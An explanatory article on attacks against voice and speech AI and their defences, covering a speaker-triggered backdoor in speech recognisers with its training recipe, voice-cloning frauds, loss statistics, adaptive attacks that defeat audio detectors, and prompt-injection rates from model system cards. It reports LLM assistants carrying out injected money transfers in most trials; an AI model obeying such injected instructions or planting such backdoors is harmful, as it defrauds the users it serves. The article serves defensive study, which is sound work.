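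The organisers' two baseline detectors had equal error rates of 29 and 36 per cent in the final test. One of them, AASIST, had an error rate below 1 per cent on the 2019 collection. The new test had unfamiliar generators, more varied recording conditions and attacks tuned against detectors. The best entry trained only on the competition's data reached 8.6 per cent, and the best entry allowed to use outside data and pretrained models reached 2.6 per cent, so wider training recovered most of the lost accuracy. But these entrants knew what kind of test they faced, while a bank has to detect speech from generators that appear after it has bought its detector.

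Journalists have tried cloned voices on their own bank accounts. In *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023), Joseph Cox of Vice described getting through the voice check at Lloyds Bank in Britain, where he also had to give his date of birth. The BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* (2024) reported that a clone of the journalist Shari Vahl's voice passed the checks at Santander and Halifax. These calls show that clones could get through at the time, but they are too few to give a success rate. They also don't show what a caller could have done next, because banks can require further proof before a payment.

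### When the real voice sets off the attack

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to supply a false voice. But if someone has planted a backdoor in the speech recogniser, the victim's real voice can trigger the attack. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the model's output when a trigger is present and otherwise leaves it working normally.

Most audio backdoors need an added or altered sound as the trigger. *GDBack* (2026), for example, delays different frequencies in a recording by different amounts. It made speaker identification models give the attacker's chosen answer more than 94 per cent of the time in all six combinations of model and data. But someone has to process the recording before the model receives it.

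The attack in *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The attacker needs some public recordings of the target and must be able to fine-tune (further train) the speech model before the victim uses it. The attacker could be an insider, a dishonest supplier or someone who has broken into the training process. Once the model is in use, the attacker needs no access to the target's device, microphone or speech.

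The training has two phases. A recogniser normally learns to write the same words whoever is speaking, so the attacker first teaches it to pay attention to identity:

loss = transcription loss + 0.3 × speaker identification loss

The attacker then trains the model on recordings of the target paired with false transcripts, mixed with normally transcribed speech from other people. Krčo and colleagues used 20 minutes of audio in the target's voice, of which two minutes were real and 18 were cloned with F5-TTS.

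The simplest backdoor replaced whatever the target said with the phrase "I am hacked". The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the test used real recordings from sessions that weren't in the training data. FLEURS is a separate collection of ordinary speech, which shows whether the tampering had side effects:

| Model | Dench's clips replaced | Other speakers' clips replaced | FLEURS clips replaced | Word error rate on FLEURS, before and after |
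|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 90% | 1.7% | 0% | 6.7% → 13.2% |
| Parakeet (Nvidia) | 97% | 0% | 0% | 9.2% → 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77% | 3.8% | 26% | 5.9% → 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92% | 3.8% | 19% | 9.9% → 26.3% |

The Parakeet backdoor would be hard to notice in normal use, but a buyer who tested the Qwen models on FLEURS would find the phrase in a fifth or a quarter of the transcripts. Dench was also an unusually good target. With four other actors, the attack on Whisper medium succeeded on 50 to 68 per cent of clips.

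The success rate on Dench's clips was 90 per cent with the cloned speech, but 73 per cent when the two real minutes were repeated to fill the 20 instead. The clones were close enough to her voice to help the model recognise her in recordings it had never processed. They were still distinguishable from it, as the tampered Whisper model's representations of real Dench, cloned Dench and other speakers formed three separate groups.

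Krčo and colleagues also built a backdoor that added or removed "not" in transcripts of the target's sentences. This is harder because the false transcript has to depend on what the person says. The backdoor worked in 35 per cent of the clips where such a change was possible.

The most serious version added an instruction to transfer $5,000 to the end of the target's transcript. An assistant built on a text model received the transcript as its user's request, in a simulated bank. The tampered Whisper model added the instruction to 93 per cent of Dench's clips, and the Qwen 3B model to 77 per cent. The researchers then took transcripts that contained it and counted how often each assistant made the transfer:

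| Source of the transcripts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 57% | 71% | 48% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 95% | 71% | 49% | 76% |

If these transcripts were typical, between 45 and 77 per cent of Dench's clips would have led to a transfer with Whisper, depending on the assistant. The result for GPT-4o with Whisper varied enormously between training runs. (The paper's abstract gives different figures, 96.9 per cent for adding the instruction and up to 87.5 per cent for carrying it out.)

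The assistants are only partly to blame. A text model that receives a forged sentence as part of its user's request has no audio to compare it with. Someone reading the transcript can see the order to transfer money, but not that the speaker's identity triggered it. Asking the user to confirm the payment would interrupt the attack, as long as the confirmation doesn't pass through the same tampered recogniser.

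The backdoor still worked more than 80 per cent of the time with moderate noise and echo. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced the average to 53 per cent, but the three training runs differed so much that the backdoor probably worked well in some and hardly at all in others.

Further training on clean speech was the most effective countermeasure for Whisper. For two of the other actors, it cut the success rate from 55 and 66 per cent to at most 2.3 per cent, even when the new data included neither actor. On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, training on one clean dataset reduced the average success rate only from 46 to 32 per cent. A company that adapts Whisper to its own recordings might therefore remove the backdoor unknowingly, while one that installs the model unchanged would keep it.

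Software that re-created the speech in a different voice before transcription also worked at first, cutting the attack's success rate on Whisper to zero for both actors. The rate rose again to 64 and 53 per cent when the attacker included recordings disguised this way in the training data.

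## Which of these attacks have been used outside the laboratory?

Criminals have stolen money with cloned voices in several countries, and television broadcasts have set off viewers' voice assistants with ordinary speech. But as of early November 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal attacking an AI system with an ultrasonic command, an altered recording or an instruction hidden in a picture.

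| Attack | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|
| Cloned voice that deceives a person | Crimes with large losses |
| Ordinary speech that sets off someone else's assistant | Deliberate use, no known loss |
| Cloned voice that passes a bank's voice check | Journalists' tests on their own accounts |
| Ultrasonic, laser and altered-music commands | Researchers' tests on products on sale |
| Altered images and AudioHijack recordings | Researchers' tests on commercial models |
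| Image patches against screen-reading agents, backdoored speech recognisers | Laboratory demonstrations |

### The Biden robocall and the false Marco Rubio

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in a voice like President Joe Biden's, advising them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, traced the calls through three companies to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), one of those companies had placed 9,581 of the calls by 7.12 that evening.

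Emails that the FCC obtained by subpoena show that the recording took little work. Kramer sent a script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8.57 on the Saturday morning and had two versions of the message by 10.13. The magician received $150. Kramer made the calls display the number of a local political operative who was running a campaign for Biden, partly because he thought voters would be more likely to answer a New Hampshire number.

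The evidence that AI was used is firmer in this case than in any other described here. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, matched the recording to ElevenLabs' software, NBC News reported that the magician had used it, and Kramer admitted ordering the message. Nobody lost money, and it is unknown how many people stayed at home because of the call.

The evidence is thinner for the impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, because the public has only the State Department's word that AI produced the voice. In July 2025, the Washington Post reported on a department cable which warned that someone had used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style in messages on Signal. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts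 had failed. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists public warnings issued in May and December 2025 about the impersonation of senior officials, which was still going on in December.

### Cases with losses

The Star (2024) reported in February that a multinational company had lost HK$200 million in Hong Kong after an employee joined a video conference with fake versions of its chief financial officer and other colleagues. The British engineering firm Arup confirmed in May that it was the company, and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. The employee had made 15 transfers worth about US$25.6 million. The claim that the fraudsters used AI comes from the police and the company. Because the fraudsters also faked faces, the case doesn't show whether fake voices alone would have deceived the employee.

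A larger case became public in November 2026, when US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people over a scheme that allegedly took more than $129 million. Katersky reports in *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies of $129M* that the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. An employee would receive an email from someone posing as the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. The group then used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes face, in a phone or video call, and referred the employee to another impostor posing as a lawyer.

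Much of this deception may have been ordinary acting. One defendant allegedly played British lawyers from a handwritten script. The script discouraged employees from talking to colleagues, who might have spotted the fraud, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake CEOs and Lawyers Tricked Companies Worldwide Into Sending $129M*. Ynetnews' *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* reports that an employee at a New York investment firm had authorised a $2.85 million payment before the operations department stopped it. These are prosecutors' allegations, and no court has tested them. Police arrested the three in Spain and Britain between June and September 2026, and the US has requested their extradition.

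A Greek gang allegedly cloned the voices of victims' relatives to convince people who doubted its phone calls. According to the police account in Newsit's *Νέα Ιωνία*, callers pretended to be arranging the installation of fibre-optic cable. If the victim hesitated, they suggested checking with a relative and asked for the relative's number. They then phoned the relative, posing as a mobile phone company, and recorded enough speech to clone the voice. When they called the victim back, they used the cloned voice to confirm that everything was in order. Police arrested two men who they say had just taken about €30,000 in valuables from a home. They have linked the gang to five more cases and put its total proceeds at over €1 million.

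Police in Brazil arrested several people over a scheme in which callers cloned lawyers' voices and took about 10 million reais from at least 12 victims, according to *AI-Generated Lawyer Voice Cloning Used in Major Fraud Scheme in São Paulo* (2026), an AI-generated OECD summary.

In other cases, the main evidence that AI was used is that the voice sounded right. The Free Press Journal's *Mumbai Cyber Fraud* (2026) describes a 69-year-old who handed over 5 million rupees after a WhatsApp call from someone who sounded like a revered figure in his community. The police were still examining the recorded calls in October 2026. A human mimic or a bad phone line could give the same impression, and listeners in the experiments on cloned voices were poor at telling real speech from synthetic.

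Headlines can hide this uncertainty. The420's *AI Voice-Cloning Fraud Strikes MP for First Time* (2026) calls the theft of 97,500 rupees from a woman in Indore the first confirmed case of voice-cloning fraud in Madhya Pradesh. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that reproduces the article, describes a "purportedly" cloned voice that someone "allegedly" used. The database also lists *25 Canadians charged in Vermont in connection with ‘grandparent scam’* (2025) under a title alleging that the ring used voice cloning to take $21 million, but the article's own headline doesn't mention AI. The $21 million therefore can't safely be counted as losses to voice cloning.

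Criminals can also use synthetic voices without copying anyone the victim knows. Bhatia, in *A Taipei Fraud Ring Trained an AI*, writes that prosecutors in Taiwan indicted 57 people in September 2026 over a romance fraud in which men phoned victims in women's voices. The ring had trained its voice changer on the voices of 22 female employees and took at least NT$900 million. Bhatia writes for a company that sells deepfake detection, so confirmation from the prosecutors would make the account more reliable.

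### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) separated out AI-related complaints for the first time in its figures for 2025. They made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of reported losses:

| Complaints that mention AI | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22,364 | $893.3 million |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Fraud against businesses by false emails or calls | 135 | $30.3 million |
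| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Impersonation of government officials | 260 | $7.1 million |

None of these rows is limited to cloned voices. The $30.3 million covers emails written by chatbots as well as fake calls from executives. The closest figure is the just over $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble.

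The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that mentions AI. This would include a complaint from someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people, but not one from a victim who never suspected that the voice was synthetic. The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete, since its rows add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million.

The FBI thinks the total is too low. It takes the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud as a whole as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The difference between the figures can't show that, because most of those frauds may have used no AI. A mention of AI by the victim was enough for a loss to count towards the $632 million, so the FBI did not confirm that AI played a part, contrary to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

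The New York indictment is a better reason to suspect an undercount. If the alleged $129 million came in evenly over the 20 months, about $77 million came in during 2025, more than twice what the FBI recorded that year for all AI-related fraud of this type. Some of the victims were outside the United States, and other victims may have reported the theft elsewhere or without mentioning AI.

Official figures from other countries are scarcer. Malaysian police were investigating more than 450 scams that used imitated voices in 2024, with losses of 2.72 million ringgit, according to the OECD's *Deepfake Scams Lead to Significant Financial Losses in Malaysia* (2024). That is about 6,000 ringgit per case, far less than the millions of dollars that companies have lost.

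### Old laws for a new kind of voice

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the Biden calls, the FCC ruled that existing US restrictions on "artificial or prerecorded" voices in phone calls also cover voices generated by AI. The restrictions mainly concern calls to people who haven't agreed to receive them, so the ruling is narrower than a ban on cloned voices.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, which forbids callers to display a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. That offence doesn't depend on the call's content, although the FCC noted that a cloned voice may be further evidence of intent. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC first sought. Kramer also faced more than two dozen state criminal charges, according to Fortune (2024), but a jury acquitted him of all of them in June 2025.

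The defendants in the New York case face charges of wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering, and the same charges would apply to a skilled human impersonator.

### Broadcasts that woke the speakers

In April 2017, Burger King ended a television advertisement with an actor saying "OK Google" and asking what a Whopper was. Viewers' Google Home speakers responded by reading out the Wikipedia article on the burger. Within hours, Google stopped the speakers from responding to the recording, but Burger King then broadcast a version that triggered them again. Pranksters also edited the article, so they could influence what the speakers read out.

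Other broadcasts had triggered viewers' devices by accident. A 2014 Microsoft advertisement gave a command to viewers' Xbox consoles. In January 2017, a newsreader repeated a story about a child who had ordered a doll's house through Alexa, and viewers complained that their devices had tried to order one.

These cases show that a single broadcast can reach many assistants at once if they respond to any voice. The Burger King advertisement did this deliberately, without permission from the speakers' owners. But everyone in the room could hear the command, so people noticed it quickly and Google could identify the source. The cases don't show that a hidden command would still work after being broadcast. Television sound doesn't carry ultrasound, and compression can damage a perturbation.

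### What the OECD calls an incident

The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. It lists the AudioHijack demonstration of May 2026 as an "AI Incident". The summary describes only a demonstration by researchers and names no victim, although the label might suggest that somebody has used the attack.

The label comes from an AI-generated explanation, which refers to "hackers" and concludes that the harm is "realized or highly plausible". The OECD, however, defines an incident as an event that has led to harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. AudioHijack fits the definition of a hazard. The OECD also warns readers not to report the monitor's entries as its official views.

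The monitor blurs this distinction elsewhere. In April 2026, officials in Tangerang, Indonesia, warned residents about fraudsters who make silent phone calls to record a voice for cloning. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Silent Call Fraud Scheme in Indonesia* (2026) mentions no particular victim but treats the scheme as leading directly to harm. An entry in the monitor is a reason to look for the original report, which for AudioHijack is a laboratory study.

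None of the titles of the FBI's public warnings and industry alerts from 2025 refers to commands hidden in sounds or pictures. The closest thing to real use is the part of the SmuggleBench collection that researchers found on the web, though these images hide a message from the model rather than give it commands. People are evidently posting such images, but the collection doesn't show how many of their makers meant to evade an AI system.

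### Why fraudsters prefer a cloned voice

A fraudster who clones a voice needs no access to the victim's software, can try the cloned voice on anyone who answers the phone, and can use the same voice-cloning subscription for the next victim. An attacker using AudioHijack needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related model, and the victim has to give the recording to the target model.

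The caller can also adapt. If an employee asks an awkward question, the fake executive can answer it or pass the employee to a fake lawyer, and the Greek gang could call back with a relative's voice. An attacker who sends a perturbation can't change it afterward and may never learn why it failed.

Most importantly, the victim hands over the money. The bank sees a payment from its real customer, so the thief doesn't have to break into the account. A hijacked assistant might send the attacker a calendar or a location, which the attacker would still have to turn into money.

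Even a very low success rate can be profitable. In the New York case, prosecutors itemised losses of $31.9 million across six companies and hospital systems, an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, the $129 million came from about 24 organisations. The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026) reports that the group targeted thousands, so about one in a hundred or fewer would have paid.

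This comparison depends on what assistants can do. As more people let assistants make payments or approve invoices, attacking one could make money as directly as a scam phone call does now.

### Why a silent attack might leave no record

Victims of voice fraud usually find out. The man in Mumbai found out when he phoned the person he thought he had helped, and a company eventually notices that millions are missing. Someone whose phone obeys an inaudible command may notice nothing, or assume that the assistant misheard. If the command only shared a location or read a calendar, there is also no missing money to alert them.

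The assistant's own history may not reveal an attack, because the speech recogniser transcribes a successful ultrasonic command as an ordinary request, which looks as though the owner had spoken it. The audio could contain the faint low-frequency trace that detectors look for, but someone would have to keep the recording and think to check it. Investigators in New Hampshire could follow phone records from company to company, but a command played from a loudspeaker in a café leaves no such records.

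A victim who suspected an attack would have trouble reporting it. The FBI's list of crime types has no entry for a hijacked assistant, so the complaint would probably be filed under "personal data breach" or "other". It would be counted as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI.

For these reasons, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no one has tried a silent attack on a single person. It is stronger evidence against a large campaign, because a video that hijacked thousands of assistants would make many of them misbehave in the same way soon after playing it, and the file would remain online for researchers to examine.

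## Which defences hold up against an attacker who knows about them?

Limits on what an assistant may do are the most dependable defences because they work even when nobody notices the attack. Filters and detectors often stop recordings made by attackers who didn't know about them, but many fail once the attacker optimises the recording to get past them.

### Why old attack files are a poor test

An attacker usually stops adjusting a recording once it works on the undefended model, so almost any extra processing can make the attack fail. That failure doesn't show whether the attacker could have made a recording that survives the processing. Researchers test this with an adaptive attack, which they design with knowledge of the defence.

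Some defences include a step that gradients can't pass through, such as rounding every sample. An attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation, as AudioHijack does with codebooks.

Even an adaptive test can be too weak. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier detector that transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. Its inventors had tried adaptive attacks, but other researchers later fooled it every time, with little extra noise, by computing recordings that worked for several lengths of that first part.

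### WaveGuard: comparing two transcripts

WaveGuard transcribes a recording, distorts it, transcribes it again, and flags it if the two transcripts differ too much. In one test, the speaker said "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", but the speech recogniser transcribed the altered recording as "browse to evil dot com". After the distortion, the transcript matched the speaker's words almost exactly.

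Hussain and colleagues tried five distortions. Three were simple: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding the samples, and weakening high and low frequencies. The other two rebuilt the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion keeps only the energy in 80 frequency bands and estimates a sound wave from it. Linear predictive coding keeps the settings of a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then passes random noise through that filter.

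When the attacker ignored the defence, WaveGuard classified 95 to 100 per cent of recordings correctly in tests with a chosen false phrase. For universal perturbations, which only spoil the transcript, it managed 83 to 92 per cent. The team then attacked its own detector on DeepSpeech:

minimise over δ: loss(x + δ, t) + loss(g(x + δ), t), while keeping the peak of δ below a limit

Here g is the distortion and t is the false text. If both versions produce t, WaveGuard finds no difference to report.

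| Distortion | Perturbation's peak, compared with the recording's | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | −45 dB (0.5%) | – |
| Weakened frequencies | −44 dB (0.6%) | 50% |
| Rounding | −37 dB (1.5%) | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | −33 dB (2.3%) | 50% |
| Mel inversion | −29 dB (3.4%) | 95.5% |
| Mel inversion, louder attack | −24 dB (6.7%) | 84% |
| Mel inversion, loudest attack | −15 dB (18%) | 50% |
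| Linear predictive coding | −29 dB (3.4%) | 86% |
| Linear predictive coding, louder attack | −24 dB (6.7%) | 72.5% |
| Linear predictive coding, loudest attack | −17 dB (15%) | 50% |

Against rounding, the attack made the two transcripts agree more closely than they do for normal speech. Given one altered and one clean recording, the detector rated the clean one as more suspicious 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

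Hussain and colleagues conclude that an attacker can defeat the two rebuilding methods only with clearly audible noise. That is plausible, but they measured only the noise's peak, and unlike Qin and colleagues' attack, theirs didn't use auditory masking. WaveGuard's poor results against AudioHijack suggest that it may also not suit newer targets.

### Dompteur: removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make them audible. Their system removes sound below the threshold of hearing, as well as frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. They train the speech recogniser Kaldi from scratch on what remains. A safety margin raises the threshold, so the filter also removes some faint sounds people can hear.

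The adaptive attacker had full access to the model and calculated gradients through both filters. The team tried to make 50 recordings transcribe as "send secret financial report", running the attack with four step sizes and keeping the least noisy success for each recording:

| Safety margin | Successful attacks | Average strength of the speech relative to the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, no filter | 50 of 50 | +5.8 dB |
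| 0 dB | 50 of 50 | +3.4 dB |
| 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

At −4.7 dB, the perturbation has roughly three times the power of the speech. The paper's headline figure, that the defence forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise, comes from comparing 37 successful attacks on ordinary Kaldi with the only two that succeeded at a margin of 12 dB.

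At 14 dB, the model got 7.83 per cent of words wrong in ordinary speech, compared with 5.90 per cent for unmodified Kaldi. Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that other recordings or better attacks might still succeed at this setting.

In a listening test with 355 people, attacks on Dompteur were easier to notice than attacks on ordinary Kaldi. But the participants could compare each clip with the original, which a victim can't do. Audible noise protects the user only if somebody hears it before the assistant acts. Dompteur would probably do little against AudioHijack, which changes echoes that people can hear.

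### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model while training it and teaches it the correct answer for each altered recording:

minimise over the model's parameters: average over recordings x of the largest loss(x + δ, correct text) that a small δ can cause

According to Hussain and colleagues, adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks on image classifiers better than filters have, but it takes much more computation. Common Voice, a public speech collection, has about 400,000 English recordings. Carlini and Wagner's attack takes about an hour per recording, so attacking each one once would take a single graphics card 46 years. Developers can use weaker attacks with fewer steps, but even ten steps make each round of training take roughly 11 times as much computation.

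The model also learns to resist only the kinds of change used in training. A model trained on faint added noise may still fail when an attacker changes the echoes or puts a sound before the speech.

### A guarantee from added noise

Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee in place of a test. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, suits questions with a fixed set of answers, such as which of ten commands somebody spoke. The system makes many copies of the recording, adds different random noise to each and takes the most common answer. A perturbation that is small compared with the noise can change only a limited share of the votes. The winning answer stays the same for any perturbation smaller than

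guaranteed distance = σ × z(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer. The function z(p) converts that share into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(0.99) is about 2.33. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the samples.

If the noise has a strength of 1 per cent of full volume and 99 per cent of the copies agree, the guaranteed distance is 0.0233. Spread evenly over the 16,000 samples in one second of sound, this allows each sample to change by about 0.018 per cent of full volume, or 6 on a scale that runs to 32,768. Hussain and colleagues' attack on the undefended recogniser had an average peak of 81. To cover a change of that size in every sample of a one-second recording, the noise would have to be about 13 times stronger, as loud as the speech in many recordings.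 For a five-second recording, the allowance for each sample falls by more than half.

The system also has to run the model hundreds or thousands of times to estimate p. Open-ended transcription and summaries are harder to certify than a choice between ten commands, because small differences in wording split the vote. The guarantee also covers only changes to a recording. It doesn't help if an attacker speaks an order aloud, because all the noisy copies will contain the order.

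### Guard models for audio

Guard models can check an assistant's replies as well as the recordings it receives. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) uses two checks. One checks the sound itself for a child's voice, the voice of any of more than 6,000 public figures, and noises such as gunfire. The other transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the text as "safe" or as one of 15 kinds of harm.

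Simple rules combine the scores. For example, a rule might block a recording if its scores for a politician's voice and for misinformation both reach 0.5. A company can change the rules without retraining the models, but an attacker who knows this rule needs to lower only one of the scores below 0.5.

AudioGuard got both the sound and the content right in 87 per cent of cases on average, compared with 74 per cent for Gemini 3 and 67 per cent for GPT-Audio. Much of its advantage comes from recognising speakers. On the benchmark's main speech test, AudioGuard scored 83 per cent and Gemini 3 scored 36 per cent, but when only the content counted, they scored 93.6 and 93.4 per cent. The tables are also inconsistent. On one set of cloned voices, AudioGuard got both parts right in 89 per cent of cases but the sound alone right in only 79 per cent, which is impossible if both figures count the same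 recordings.

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on recordings from AdvWave, a jailbreak Kang had helped develop, and it judged 95 per cent of them correctly. But AdvWave's noises target other models, and the paper reports no adaptive attack on AudioGuard. An obvious target for one is Whisper, which transcribes the audio for AudioGuard's text check. Raina and colleagues used a sound to stop smaller Whisper models from transcribing speech. A similar sound that worked on AudioGuard's version would leave the text check with nothing to judge. That version is public, so an attacker could try to compute such a sound for it.

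A guard of this kind also checks for harmful content, but a prompt injection need not contain any, and an AudioHijack recording may produce an ordinary transcript. In Feng and colleagues' comparison of ten models, another guard also blocked many harmless requests.

### What developers report about agents that read screens

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, gives success rates for instructions hidden in material that an agent processes. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, using attacks or software from the security company Gray Swan in two of the three below. These results are for Opus 5 with extended thinking:

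| Test | Tries | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed collection of 1,130 attacks, including some on computer use | Up to 15 | 2.0% chance of at least one success | Not tested |
| Computer use, with Gray Swan's adaptive attack software | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of tries, 1 scenario | 0.25% of tries, 1 scenario |
| Browser use, with attacks by professional testers | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.7% of tries, 11 scenarios | No successes |

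In the computer-use test, the safeguard was a set of detectors that check incoming material for injected instructions. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the agent.

The 0.54 per cent average for computer use reflects about 15 successes in 2,800 tries, all in the same scenario, where roughly one try in 13 worked. The perfect browser result also leaves some doubt, because if 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. The card calls this test adaptive but doesn't make clear whether the testers refined their attacks against the safeguards as well as the model.

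Even so, the improvement within 2026 is large. VentureBeat reported results from the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which covered attacks on the model as an agent using a graphical interface. A single attempt had a 17.8 per cent success rate without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The last two rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test was probably similar to the one in which Opus 5 failed in a single scenario.

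Safeguards outside the model can account for much of an improvement in resistance to attacks. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, which gave an adaptive attacker 100 tries per environment, 8.0 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards, 7.6 per cent with the old safeguards and 1.4 per cent with the new ones.

On Gray Swan's fixed collection, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 20.0 per cent chance of failing at least once in 15 tries, and Meta's Muse Spark had a 16.5 per cent chance. The comparison comes from a competitor, though the UK and US governments' AI institutes helped to build the collection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved.

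The card's section on prompt injection includes no speech tests and mentions no computed image perturbations. Its low rates therefore don't show how Opus 5 would respond to a malicious image patch or how other companies' voice assistants would respond to AudioHijack. For speech, the evidence still comes mainly from outside researchers.

### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Even if the stranger's recording fools the assistant into trying to email the user's calendar to the attacker, ordinary software can still block the email. For example, a rule can allow email only to saved contacts. However carefully the attacker computed the sound, it doesn't affect this rule, as long as the software enforces the rule and the model can't change it.

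| Limit | What it stops | What can still happen | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that processes the recording has no tools | The email | A false summary or a fraudulent link | The assistant can't act on a request in the recording |
| The software shows each email and waits for approval | The email, if the user checks it | The user approves without reading | An extra step for every email |
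| Email goes only to saved contacts | An email to a stranger | An unwanted email to a contact | The user has to add new addresses by hand |

The first limit gives data fewer privileges than the user's instructions. One model summarises the recording, and the software displays the summary but never treats it as a command. A second model, which has access to email and the calendar, receives only the user's own request. It therefore can't add a party to the calendar if the date is in a voice message from the user's sister. The developer could let the first model pass on a date and nothing else. An attacker could then supply a wrong date, but not an email address.

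Separate rights don't help when the assistant receives the attacker's command as the user's own speech, as it does with an ultrasonic command or the tampered speech recogniser that Krčo and colleagues built. Asking the user to confirm can stop both attacks, unless the assistant accepts a spoken "yes", which the attacker could also inject. A tap on the screen is safer. The screen should show the email's actual recipient and contents, because a hijacked model might describe them misleadingly.

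People who are often asked to confirm actions learn to approve them without reading, so it makes sense to ask only for payments, unlocking doors and messages to new recipients. An automatic check on outgoing actions, such as the classifier in Anthropic's browser test, can reduce interruptions, but an attacker may be able to fool it.

Narrow permissions are set in advance, so they don't depend on a decision made during the attack. An assistant summarising a recording, for example, doesn't need access to the calendar. Anthropic warns in its card that injections are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. Blocking email alone may not be enough, because an assistant with web access could still leak the calendar's contents by putting them in the address of a page it requests from the attacker's site.

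Xu and colleagues point out that some voice assistants start preparing an action before the speaker has finished, so a correction may come too late. They recommend treating the end of speech and the decision to act as separate events. They also recommend that the assistant check what its action changed, repair any mistake and tell the user. Such repairs could reverse an unwanted calendar entry, but they couldn't recall an email the attacker had already read.

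### Defences against cloned voices

A watermark is a faint pattern that a voice generator adds to everything it produces and that matching software can detect. It can help trace a recording to the service that made it. The absence of a watermark doesn't show that a call is genuine, because criminals can use a generator that doesn't add one, such as an open model they run themselves. An attacker who has the detector can also look for a perturbation that hides the watermark, as with any other classifier. Playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker or sending it over a phone line may also damage the pattern.

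Protective noise is an adversarial perturbation that a speaker adds to a recording before publishing it, to make a voice-cloning system compute the wrong description of their voice. Once the recording is public, the speaker can't improve the noise, but the attacker can filter the file, compress it or wait for a new cloning system. The noise also has to work on systems the speaker has never tested, and perturbations for speech often fail to transfer from one system to another. It can't protect older recordings published without it or phone conversations, and the Greek gang took its samples from phone calls.

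Spoofing detectors can add a check at a bank, but they too need updating as new voice generators appear. Someone who gets a suspicious call can avoid judging the voice at all by hanging up and calling a number they already had, such as one from their contacts or the company directory. A better voice clone doesn't help the attacker, who would have to take over that number or redirect its calls.

This check works only if the victim places the call and chooses the number. Otherwise fraudsters can imitate it, as the Greek gang did by making the confirming call itself. Victims also can't rely on the number on the screen, since callers can fake it, as Kramer did.

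Calling back takes a few minutes and fails if the real person doesn't answer, which is awkward when the caller claims to be in trouble. A family can agree to ring a second relative in that case. A company can hold large payments until another employee approves them, much as the operations department did when it stopped the $2.85 million payment in New York.
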